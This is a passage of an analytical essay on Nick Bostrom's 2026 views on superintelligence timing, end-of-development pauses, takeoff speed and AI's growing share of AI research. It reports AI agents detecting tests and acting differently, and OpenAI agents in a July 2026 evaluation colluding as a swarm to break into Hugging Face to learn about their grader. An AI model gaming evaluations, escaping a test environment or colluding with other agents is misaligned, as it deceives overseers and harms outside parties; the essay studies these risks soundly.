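The model still makes assumptions about the takeoff. During the pause, AGI exists and becomes safer, but it does not turn into an uncontrolled superintelligence. After the launch, either everybody dies immediately or the death rate immediately drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old. An actual superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to eight billion people, even if the takeoff took only a week.

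In the 2014 book, a takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human level, so most or all of the pause would be part of the takeoff. If an AGI could become superintelligent in a week, but its developers held it back for 1.3 years first, the pause would turn a fast takeoff into a moderate one in elapsed time. In terms of the book's equation, the developers would have cut the optimization power spent on improving the system without making it any harder to improve, so it could still advance very quickly once they resumed.

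Bostrom similarly warns that if a pause stops AI development but hardware and algorithms keep improving, lifting it could lead to "explosive advances in AI" that are riskier than steady progress. This combines two ideas from his 2014 book, the hardware overhang and the possibility that better algorithms might be waiting for use. He also repeats that people learn from living with weaker systems, and that such a pause would deprive them of the chance. In 2026 he still believed that unused resources could speed up a takeoff, but he presented this as one way a pause might go wrong, not as the expected outcome.

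In footnote 7, he acknowledges that there may be no specific moment when anyone launches superintelligence. It might arrive through "a more continuous and distributed process" of small advances, new releases and integration into the economy. He models a single launch because it makes the main considerations easier to see, and says they should carry over to more complicated cases.

Bostrom uses the footnote mainly to justify a simplification. His 2014 book already treated the takeoff as a process that might be both smooth and fast, so calling it continuous is not a change. Calling it "distributed" departs further from the book, where one project may privately pull ahead of all the others. It fits what he told Bullas in 2024, that useful systems seem to be arriving before fully general ones. But he writes only that the process *may* be continuous and distributed, which is too weak a claim to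 count as a revision of the book's view.

His expectation that the considerations carry over to a gradual launch is convincing for the basic trade-off, since delay still means more deaths and may still reduce the risk. It's less convincing for the short pause at the end. Suppose a company releases a slightly better system every two months, and none of them is obviously the first AGI. The company can't tell when Phase 2a has begun, and by the time it decides to pause, millions of customers are using a system that is almost as capable. The rapid gains in safety might also be spread over a dozen releases, so that a pause wouldn't be especially valuable at any one point.

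### What a pause at the end requires

During the pause, the developers need to run the AGI to study it, and Bostrom hopes it will also help with safety research. A system that can do this research can probably also do research on making AI more capable, so for the pause to work, the developers have to control what it works on and prevent anyone from copying it. They need some confidence in this control before the pause starts, although the pause is supposed to produce the evidence that the system is safe.

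They also need time to stop it. If the takeoff lasts two days and the company's board takes a week to meet, the takeoff will be over before the board can pause it. A pause lasting months is possible only if the takeoff lasts at least as long, or if AGI can't begin a takeoff until its developers give it more computing power or wider access. The model assumes the second condition, because it treats the launch as a decision. Bostrom does not say how often that condition would hold, so the assumption is not evidence that he had come to think a fast takeoff less likely.

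Finally, a developer that stops needs rivals who are far behind or who stop too. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. A company four months ahead could complete the 3.6 months of Phase 2a, but it could not pause for 1.3 years unless its rivals agreed to wait.

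A government could impose a longer pause, but it might keep the pause too long or exempt military projects, which would shift the work to people with less public oversight. Bostrom thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He had described the same danger to Read in 2023. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but the ban might never end, and enforcing it could require something close to a global police state.

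He is more favourable to limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could stop alone without falling behind, but both countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. This would work only if the takeoff were slow enough for them to negotiate, or if they had made the agreement before it began.

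Even without enemies or rivals, a pause might go on indefinitely. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are healthy and fairly young. He thinks competition would probably prevent this. A single dominant company or international body would find it easier to pause, but it could also fall into the habit of delaying.

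### Objections from Häggström and LessWrong readers

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for a rush towards superintelligence while leaving himself able to deny it by saying that he was only working out what follows from a person-affecting view. On LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that he expected people to quote the narrow calculation as if it supported acceleration in general.

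Bostrom told Kulveit that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", or that it was the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different ethical theories share the decision. He found it useful to study one part at a time. He also admitted that people might well misuse the paper in the way Kulveit feared, and said the same was true of much of his other work.

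This settles what Bostrom believes, but he doesn't always keep to the paper's stated limits. In the conclusions he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that he means only for people now alive. In the version on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible". He does state that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström is right that readers can easily take away something bolder.

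Kulveit and Häggström both objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to do well, or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper covers concern for children, which favours a later launch, and that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. In the paper he suggests the two roughly cancel out. He agreed that many people want humanity to continue, but said this belonged in the analysis he had set aside. His position is consistent, but it means the paper leaves out something existing people want, as well as the interests of people who don't exist yet.

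Häggström also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions this. Kulveit had raised a related point, that the surgery comparison leaves no room for the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He also expected the actual decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are not ideally legitimate, so he thought the useful question was how people might influence them.

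He explains why someone might do the calculation, but not whose permission a launch would need. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom shows that people's interests conflict. An earlier date is better for those who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A 75-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a 30 per cent risk this year, while a healthy 20-year-old would do better to wait a decade. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier, but the 20-year-old has not agreed to that.

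Another participant compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone in pursuit of a goal, and argued that earlier generations would have gambled humanity away if they had followed it. The simple rule does imply this. If people in the year 1300 had faced a choice between their ordinary 40 years and a 5 per cent chance of another 1,400, the gamble would have been worth 70 years on average. By that rule they should have taken it, and humanity would probably have died out.

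Bostrom replied that governments put little weight on people who might exist in the distant future. He said they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and leave later generations with large debts. His critic agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers had explored the opposite view, which is even further from how governments decide, and that philosophers normally work out what follows from positions they may not hold.

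The reader who had found the error in the paper asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their maximum life expectancy to make a launch safer for later generations. With a 20 per cent initial risk and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years from now. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Every launch date in the paper's first timing table moves back by at least four years. This is the most damaging objection to any practical use of the paper, because it keeps almost all of the model and requires only modest concern for people not yet born.

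Several readers thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to save people alive now. Longevity medicine might extend their lives without superintelligence, and cryonics, freezing people after death, might preserve them until doctors can revive them. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied, agreeing that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer. But he pointed out that few people have signed up for cryonics, that longevity research has been slow, and that a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. He added that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a "much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

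One reader also complained that death is not the worst possible outcome. If a few powerful people aligned superintelligence to themselves, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model includes only a good outcome and annihilation, so it leaves this out. Suppose a launch had a 50 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 good years, a 10 per cent chance of killing them, and a 40 per cent chance of giving them 1,400 years that were as bad as the good ones were good. On average, launching would be worth 140 good years, still more than the 40 they would get without it. If the chance of servitude rose to 48 per cent and the chance of death fell to 2 per cent, the average would be only 28, and it would be better never to launch.

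## 2026 interviews: is recursive self-improvement under way?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided forecasting when AGI would arrive or how quickly it would become superintelligent. Later in 2026, interviewers asked him about both, and about whether AI had already begun to improve itself. He told one interviewer that AI systems were already close to human level, and another that machines would surpass all human skills. On his website, he writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". He does not give a year or a probability of a fast takeoff in any of these statements.

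### Help with research, or a loop

The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Bostrom about recursive self-improvement in *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?*, an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI released on 13 May 2026. The episode outline gives almost three minutes to "Recursive self-improvement: Are we there yet?" and then moves on to physical limits and timelines. The podcast wrote these headings, so they are not evidence that Bostrom answered yes. He doesn't mention recursive self-improvement on his website or in Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, a long conversation mostly about his habits and tastes. That interview is undated, but it was online by 23 June 2026 and Bostrom refers to the World Cup final as upcoming, so it probably took place in the first half of the year.

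A yes would also need interpretation, because recursive self-improvement can happen to very different degrees. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and AI tools add 25. By the 2014 book's equation, progress is then 25 per cent faster than without the tools, as long as AI hasn't become harder to improve. If the tools still add only 25 units five years later, they are useful, but there is no loop because better AI isn't producing more help. In a loop, the contribution grows as the systems improve, say from 25 to 50 to 100. The book's crossover comes when machines contribute more than everyone else together, which here means more than 100 units.

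Someone could therefore say in 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun, meaning the first 25 units, and still expect the crossover to be ten years away. If the remaining problems are also 25 per cent harder, 25 per cent more research effort makes progress no faster than before.

Bostrom's own use of AI is closer to ordinary assistance than to recursive self-improvement. He told Raskin that he asks Claude and other models ordinary questions and uses them as "a preliminary critic" of his ideas, to find literature, and to proofread. He said he does his deep thinking separately, without distractions, and that even on a good day 45 minutes of it is an achievement. But one philosopher's routine is poor evidence about AI laboratories, where much of the work is programming and a computer can quickly check whether a program runs.

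The effect of physical limits on a takeoff depends on how far above the human level they are. If capability started at the human level and doubled every month, a limit at twice the human level would stop growth after one month, while a limit a million times above it would stop growth after about 20 months. In 2020 Bostrom told Fridman that AI was very unlikely to hit a ceiling at or near the human level. His remark to Raskin that "all human skills will be surpassed" suggests that he still believed this in 2026, though he did not say how far AI would surpass them.

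### What he thought he had got right

Bostrom told Raskin that it would have been better if his warnings had been wrong, because the world would be safer. He called researchers' current difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication", but this does not extend to his claims about speed. A takeoff starts only when AI reaches the human level, so the years since 2014 have not directly tested the book's claims about how long one would last.

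He was more positive about the route AI had taken in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années* ("Humans could benefit from AI for thousands of years"), a French-language interview from around August 2026. He said that in some ways developments were better than people might have feared. Systems close to the human level already existed, he said, and they communicated in natural language and understood human concepts. He added that alignment was still far from solved and the risk remained considerable.

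Bostrom also told Watson that people find superintelligence easier to take seriously when AI improves every year. He said a sudden scientific discovery that quickly led to superintelligence would have left much less time to prepare and made it harder to draw attention to alignment. He had made a similar comparison when speaking to Bullas in 2024. Both times he was describing how AI had approached the human level, not how quickly it would advance beyond it.

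### What might grow by 240 per cent a year

Bostrom returned to Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2026. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary from a company that condenses books and podcasts, dates the episode to 14 July and includes a striking figure, that computing power for AI is growing by about 240 per cent a year. Taken literally, growth of 240 per cent multiplies a quantity by 3.4. People sometimes use such figures loosely to mean that a quantity grows *to* 240 per cent of its earlier size, which multiplies it by only 2.4. The difference is large after a few years:

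| Reading | Yearly multiplication | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 240 per cent | 3.4 | 6.8 months | About 450 times |
| Grows to 240 per cent | 2.4 | 9.5 months | About 80 times |

Shortform does not specify which computing power it means. It attributes the growth to better hardware and to investment that took the field from small academic projects to data centres costing billions of dollars, so the figure can't describe the speed of a single chip. It could be the computing power used to train the largest models, or all that is available for AI. These can grow at different rates, since a company that buys ten times as many chips might use most of them to answer customers' questions and hardly increase the size of its training runs.

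On either reading, the figure measures the inputs to AI, not how capable AI becomes. If the computing power developers use grows 3.4-fold a year, and capability on some scale doubles with each tenfold increase, then capability doubles about every 23 months. If each doubling requires a hundredfold increase, it takes almost four years.

The figure is not evidence of recursive self-improvement either. People can multiply computing power by raising money and building data centres, even if AI does none of the research. Growth that depends on spending also has to slow eventually. If better hardware accounts for a 1.4-fold gain each year, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year, and a budget of $1 billion would reach about $85 billion in five years.

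According to Shortform, Bostrom said that more than 65 million people die each year from preventable causes, but his own paper puts deaths from *all* causes at about 62 million a year. He may have been counting deaths that superintelligence could one day prevent, but a reader of the summary would probably think of malaria and unsafe water.

Shortform's account of an intelligence explosion has the same problem. It says that superintelligence, once achieved, might trigger an explosion by designing still more capable versions of itself. In the 2014 book, the explosion is mainly how a machine at about the human level *becomes* superintelligent. If Bostrom now thought the explosion came only afterwards, he would have dropped a central part of his argument about takeoff. More likely, the summary reversed the order or the speakers used "superintelligence" loosely. The summary doesn't give a probability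 of an explosion or estimate how long one would last.

### "Presumably not very far off"

The sentence on Bostrom's website is better evidence of what he expects, because he chose the words himself. It reads in full: "The world is quickening, and the birth of superintelligence presumably not very far off." He hedges with "presumably" but gives no date or probability. Others therefore can't compare his view with their own or check it later as they could a forecast of, say, a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2032. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2045 could both call it "not very far off", especially if they are used to thinking about the next million years.

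The sentence about superintelligence on Bostrom's website is undated. The page lists awards from 2025, so he last revised it that year or later. He also writes there that "monitoring the situation" risks becoming a full-time occupation, and he made almost the same remark to Raskin and Watson in 2026. The sentence about superintelligence may therefore be from 2026 too, but he could have written it some months earlier.

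His comments in 2025 came close to this. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quoted him from an interview with The London Standard, in which he said "It's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI. The table puts his statements about dates side by side:

| When | Where | Milestone | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Interview with Read | AGI | No clear barrier to it within the next year or two |
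| By May 2025 | Video with Ford | Superintelligence | Nobody can be confident it won't come within a year or two, but it will probably take longer |
| By September 2025 | The London Standard, quoted by Al-Sibai | AGI | The world is on track towards it |
| July 2026 | Rogan's podcast, in Shortform's words | Superintelligence | It could come within a few years; nobody can be confident it is decades away |
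| 2025 or 2026 | Bostrom's website | Superintelligence | Presumably not very far off |

The early date that Bostrom won't rule out has moved later as time has passed. In 2023 he wouldn't rule out a year or two, which meant the end of 2025 at the latest. In May 2025 the same period ran to May 2027. Shortform mentions two years and four years as possibilities in July 2026, or 2028 and 2030. He never called the early date likely, so the shift doesn't mean that his forecasts keep failing. It also doesn't show that his expected date is getting closer.

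His confidence may have risen slightly. He told Ford that an early arrival was possible, whereas the website describes what he presumes will happen. Someone who gave superintelligence a 5 per cent chance within two years but expected to wait half a century could agree with the first statement but hardly with the second. However, he had already called AI timelines "fairly short" in 2024, so any change since then is small.

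The statements also indirectly suggest that Bostrom still thought a slow takeoff less likely than a shorter one, as he had told Bullas in 2024. If AI is already close to the human level and superintelligence is not very far off, the takeoff is unlikely to last decades. For example, if AGI arrived in 2028, a thirty-year takeoff would put superintelligence in 2058, which few people would call not very far off. A takeoff of either one week or six years would fit much better, so the statements don't show whether he expected a fast or a moderate takeoff.

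On his website, Bostrom is more pessimistic about how well people have prepared for advanced AI than about when it will arrive. In a note beside *Superintelligence*, he complains that people spent the years since its publication "on the couch munching potato chips". He made a similar joke about popcorn to The New York Times in 2023. He now adds that there is some sense of alarm, but that it is unclear whether people can get into shape in time.

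### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2026 Bostrom said in NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* that AI agents can often tell whether they are in training, in a test or in real use. He said their written reasoning shows that they sometimes decide, for strategic reasons, to behave differently "because they think this is just a test". He had hardly discussed this danger in his 2024 interviews, but he covered related research in April 2026, in a public conversation with the physicist Brian Greene. The programme for that event, World Science Festival's *Artificial Utopia?*, lists findings about what the most advanced AI systems can detect.

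In 2026 Bostrom described existing AI systems as understanding when they were being tested and adjusting their behaviour, something he had to imagine in 2014. This behaviour is an important part of the treacherous turn, his 2014 book's idea that an AI might behave well only while it is weak. He did not say that existing systems were waiting to seize power, and a system can behave differently in a test for other reasons, such as treating the situation as fictional.

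Such behaviour makes tests misleading even without a hidden plan. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in all of them, but takes the other 100 for real use and does something harmful in ten. Researchers would record a failure rate of 1 per cent, but customers would experience 10 per cent. Researchers can still detect the difference while models write down their suspicions, because they can separate the tests a model recognised from those it did not. A model that did not write down its suspicions would be much harder to assess.

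Bostrom also repeated the idea behind the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He told NDTV that AI systems would discuss moral philosophy better than many philosophers, but that the motivation to act on their conclusions is "a separate component". A clever psychopath could read all the philosophy and still not care about what is good.

The NDTV article's headline and opening overstate what Bostrom said about consciousness. NDTV reported that, in his view, AI agents had become sentient and reached human-like consciousness for all practical purposes. In the quoted interview, he said only that it is "not impossible" that some current systems have various forms and degrees of consciousness. He was much more confident that they are aware of their situation, which does not require them to feel anything.

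### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

NDTV also asked Bostrom about the most serious AI incident of the summer, in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bostrom described the agents as a swarm whose members had discovered they could communicate. He said some experiments would help the group but make an individual agent lose its high score, or probably "kill" it. Other agents pressed these individuals to go ahead, and many agreed, though one backed out at the last moment.

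In NDTV's transcription, Bostrom says the agents wanted to learn more about their "creator", but he may have said "grader". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That motive would be less mysterious, but it doesn't change the fact that the agents broke in.

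The incident complicates the contrast between one dominant AI and many competing ones. Bostrom's book is largely about a single project pulling ahead, and critics have replied that the world now has many AI systems. But a thousand agents that give up their own scores for a common purpose can behave more like one large system than a thousand rivals. Whether power is spread out therefore depends on how many independent goals the systems have, as well as how many systems there are. The attack fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage, and Bostrom did not claim otherwise.

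### Keep building, then slow down

Thompson's podcast advertised its May episode as explaining why Bostrom "believes we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". That is stronger than his reply to Kulveit, in which he said he would not argue that the stance in his timing paper was the correct one. He was similarly careful when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him for WIRED after the paper came out. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Levy called the paper's argument "quite a leap" from Bostrom's earlier dark musings and asked what had changed. Bostrom answered that he was a "fretful optimist", excited about what AI could do for people but aware that it could really go wrong, and that the paper covered only one aspect of the question.

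Bostrom admitted to Levy that some of the "doomers" had irked him. In reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence, he said it is even more probable that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Levy pointed out that if superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is born afterwards. Bostrom said he had been very concerned about that too, but that the paper addressed a different question.

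On The a16z Show, Bostrom called a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years with superintelligence "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* dates the episode to 19 November 2026. In his timing paper, the 1,400-year figure assumes a yearly risk of death of 0.07 per cent. If superintelligence also prevented most accidents and infections and cut that risk to 0.01 per cent, the average would be 10,000 years. These figures assume a successful launch and don't indicate when one might happen.

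According to Shortform, Bostrom told Rogan in July that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make the outcome much safer. He doubted that companies would slow down voluntarily because of the commercial and national-security pressure on them. This matches his timing paper, which recommends quick development followed by a short pause. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI agents because existing safeguards could not stop them from forming swarms and going rogue. He wanted the slowdown to start well before the point Bostrom had in mind.

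The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Bostrom's version of the pause, which depends on developers being able to study a very capable system while keeping it under control. The agents in July broke out during an evaluation, and developers would be doing that kind of work with more capable systems throughout the pause.

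## Does gradual progress so far count against a fast takeoff?

Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, AI companies have improved language models gradually, and no model has suddenly surpassed human level. Many readers think this refutes Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Whether they are right depends on which route to a fast takeoff they have in mind.

In one version of a fast takeoff, AI is of little use until someone finds a missing insight, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. The useful systems of recent years count heavily against this version, and Bostrom had moved away from it by 2024. In the other version, AI systems near human level take over their own improvement, and that feedback makes the takeoff fast. Progress below human level is only indirect evidence for or against this version.

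### A long approach and a short final step

The book defines takeoff as starting when a machine reaches the human level, so slow progress up to that point is compatible with a takeoff lasting days and doesn't refute the book. But this definition isn't evidence that progress after that point will be fast.

Steady progress should still shift opinions a little. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance might think years of steady progress beforehand are 60 per cent likely if a fast takeoff is coming and 90 per cent likely if it isn't. After seeing those years, they should lower their estimate to 31 per cent. If they had believed in the missing insight, and so thought steady progress only 10 per cent likely before a fast takeoff, they should lower it to 7 per cent.

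### Why the speed-up should begin early

A weakness of this defence is that a machine can help build its successor before it matches people at everything. In the book's equation, this help adds to the effort at once, so growth should speed up well before the human level, leaving a smaller sudden step at the end. Companies that hire from one another and buy the same chips should also have similar systems throughout.

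The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Even so, he said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

How early the speed-up becomes visible depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI did its share instantly and at no cost, and people spread themselves over the rest, research could speed up by at most these factors:

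| Share of research that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace of research, while going from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies it by five. If the automated share rose from zero by ten percentage points a year, research would be twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. The gradual view is right that the speed-up starts early, but most of it could still come near the end, even if automation rises smoothly.

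The views differ more clearly in what they predict:

| | Fast final step | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the human level | May stay on its old trend | Speeds up for years |
| AI's share of research | The last tasks fall quickly | The last tasks hold out for years |
| Gap between companies | May be small, then widens suddenly | Stays small |
| Pace after the human level | Breaks sharply upwards | Continues the earlier curve |

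AI research may also be one of the first kinds of work that machines take over completely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons: the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows well. An intelligence explosion might then begin while AI is still worse than people at many other jobs. By the book's definition, the takeoff would start partway through the explosion.

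### What the capability trends show

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a system can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

According to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

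The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and about 17-fold at the newer one. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to only about a third of one doubling.

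This is the early speed-up that the gradual view predicts, but AI's help with research may not have caused it. Companies had also begun to train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, and a new training method can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

The measure also covers a narrow range of tasks, all from software engineering or research and taking people at most 16 hours, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses software tasks. The measure is therefore a reasonable guide to whether AI can help build AI, but a poor guide to whether AI has general human ability. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a sharp acceleration now would be hard to see.

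The time horizon would have to double about seven times to go from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take 20 months at the newer rate or four years at the older one. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AGI, so neither figure is an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen by around 14 points a year, so on this index progress sped up once and has since been fairly steady.

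Ordinary inputs seem sufficient to explain that climb. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms each year need only a third of the previous year's computing power to get the same result. Together, these increase effective computing power 12- to 15-fold a year. A tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the index, so the score should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, which is slightly more than it has risen.

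This is a rough check, since the estimate for algorithms dates from 2024 and companies have published little about training compute since then. The algorithmic progress may also already include AI's help. But the index shows no sign that anything beyond the usual inputs is speeding up progress.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI has taken over research work in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that staff at first wrote code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026.

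AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

Even if the 26 per cent figure were right and AI did that work instantly, research would move only 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if some of the work was extra experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. The growth in AI's share of the work matters more than its current level. Another 25 percentage points every five months would bring the share close to 100 per cent by the end of 2027, though the remaining work may be harder to hand over.

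OpenAI's spending rose similarly. A chart that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog shows the median OpenAI researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

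Some evidence suggests that AI can also help with judgement. Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers chose the next step in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, GPT-6 Astra still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people could solve in hours or days.

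### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a stricter test than whether AI helps with research, because each improvement has to lead to enough extra research to produce another improvement at least as large.

They multiply three quantities:

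$$
\text{return to research}\times\text{extra effort per point}\times 6.5>1
$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly triple each year in their estimates, so the return is about 1. The figure of 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency into points on Epoch's index. The condition then holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, because that extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly another point.

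To estimate the actual figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

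The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and engineering is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

An average can also hide a recent rise. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a point over the first ten points, it must have grown by about 22 per cent a point over the last six to reach four times the starting level. In that case, the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

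The threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research, which would lower the threshold to between 13 and 8 per cent. With the highest return and the fourfold productivity gain, the loop would be just strong enough. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the return falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 23 per cent. Faster growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

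Two METR employees who co-wrote the paper published a note on it in July (METR, 2026), so the calculation was already circulating before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. "Not yet" is the best reading of the paper's evidence, but it is not strong evidence about 2027.

### What could stop an explosion

Chan's co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They too think that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They describe recent progress as "rapid but largely steady" and say that an explosion would be a qualitative change from it. So in their view, we would see steady progress at this stage whether or not an explosion is coming.

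They name four obstacles: ideas get harder to find, experiments and training need more chips and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes simply take time. Once AI does all the research, the effect of the first obstacle depends on the return to research. Progress slows if that return is below 1, continues at the same pace if it is exactly 1 (the value Cunningham and colleagues use), and accelerates if it is above 1.

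Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. At that pace, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. If the pace followed the kind of curve the book derives from falling recalcitrance, those 18 months would bring almost four years of today's progress, and the next six years' worth would take about two months.

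Their evidence on the other obstacles is weaker. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back, and the evidence on computing power is mixed. Small experiments need little computing power, but they may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model. If experiments have to get larger as models do, a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

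AI may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. If an orchard has 100 apples, a robot that picks 60 in an hour looks revolutionary, but a person with a ladder still has to pick the other 40. A taller robot could reach more, so the pace of progress depends on whether AI's abilities grow faster with each generation than the remaining improvements get harder to make.

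A bottleneck can reduce an intelligence explosion to a brief spurt of progress. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one part 100 times more efficient but can't improve the other, the whole process still needs 50.5% of the original computing power. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to the first part barely increase it.

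### The time each round takes

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord adds a limit that Bostrom's equation leaves out. In the equation, every gain in intelligence immediately adds to the effort behind the next, but a real AI has to design, train and test its successor first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough.

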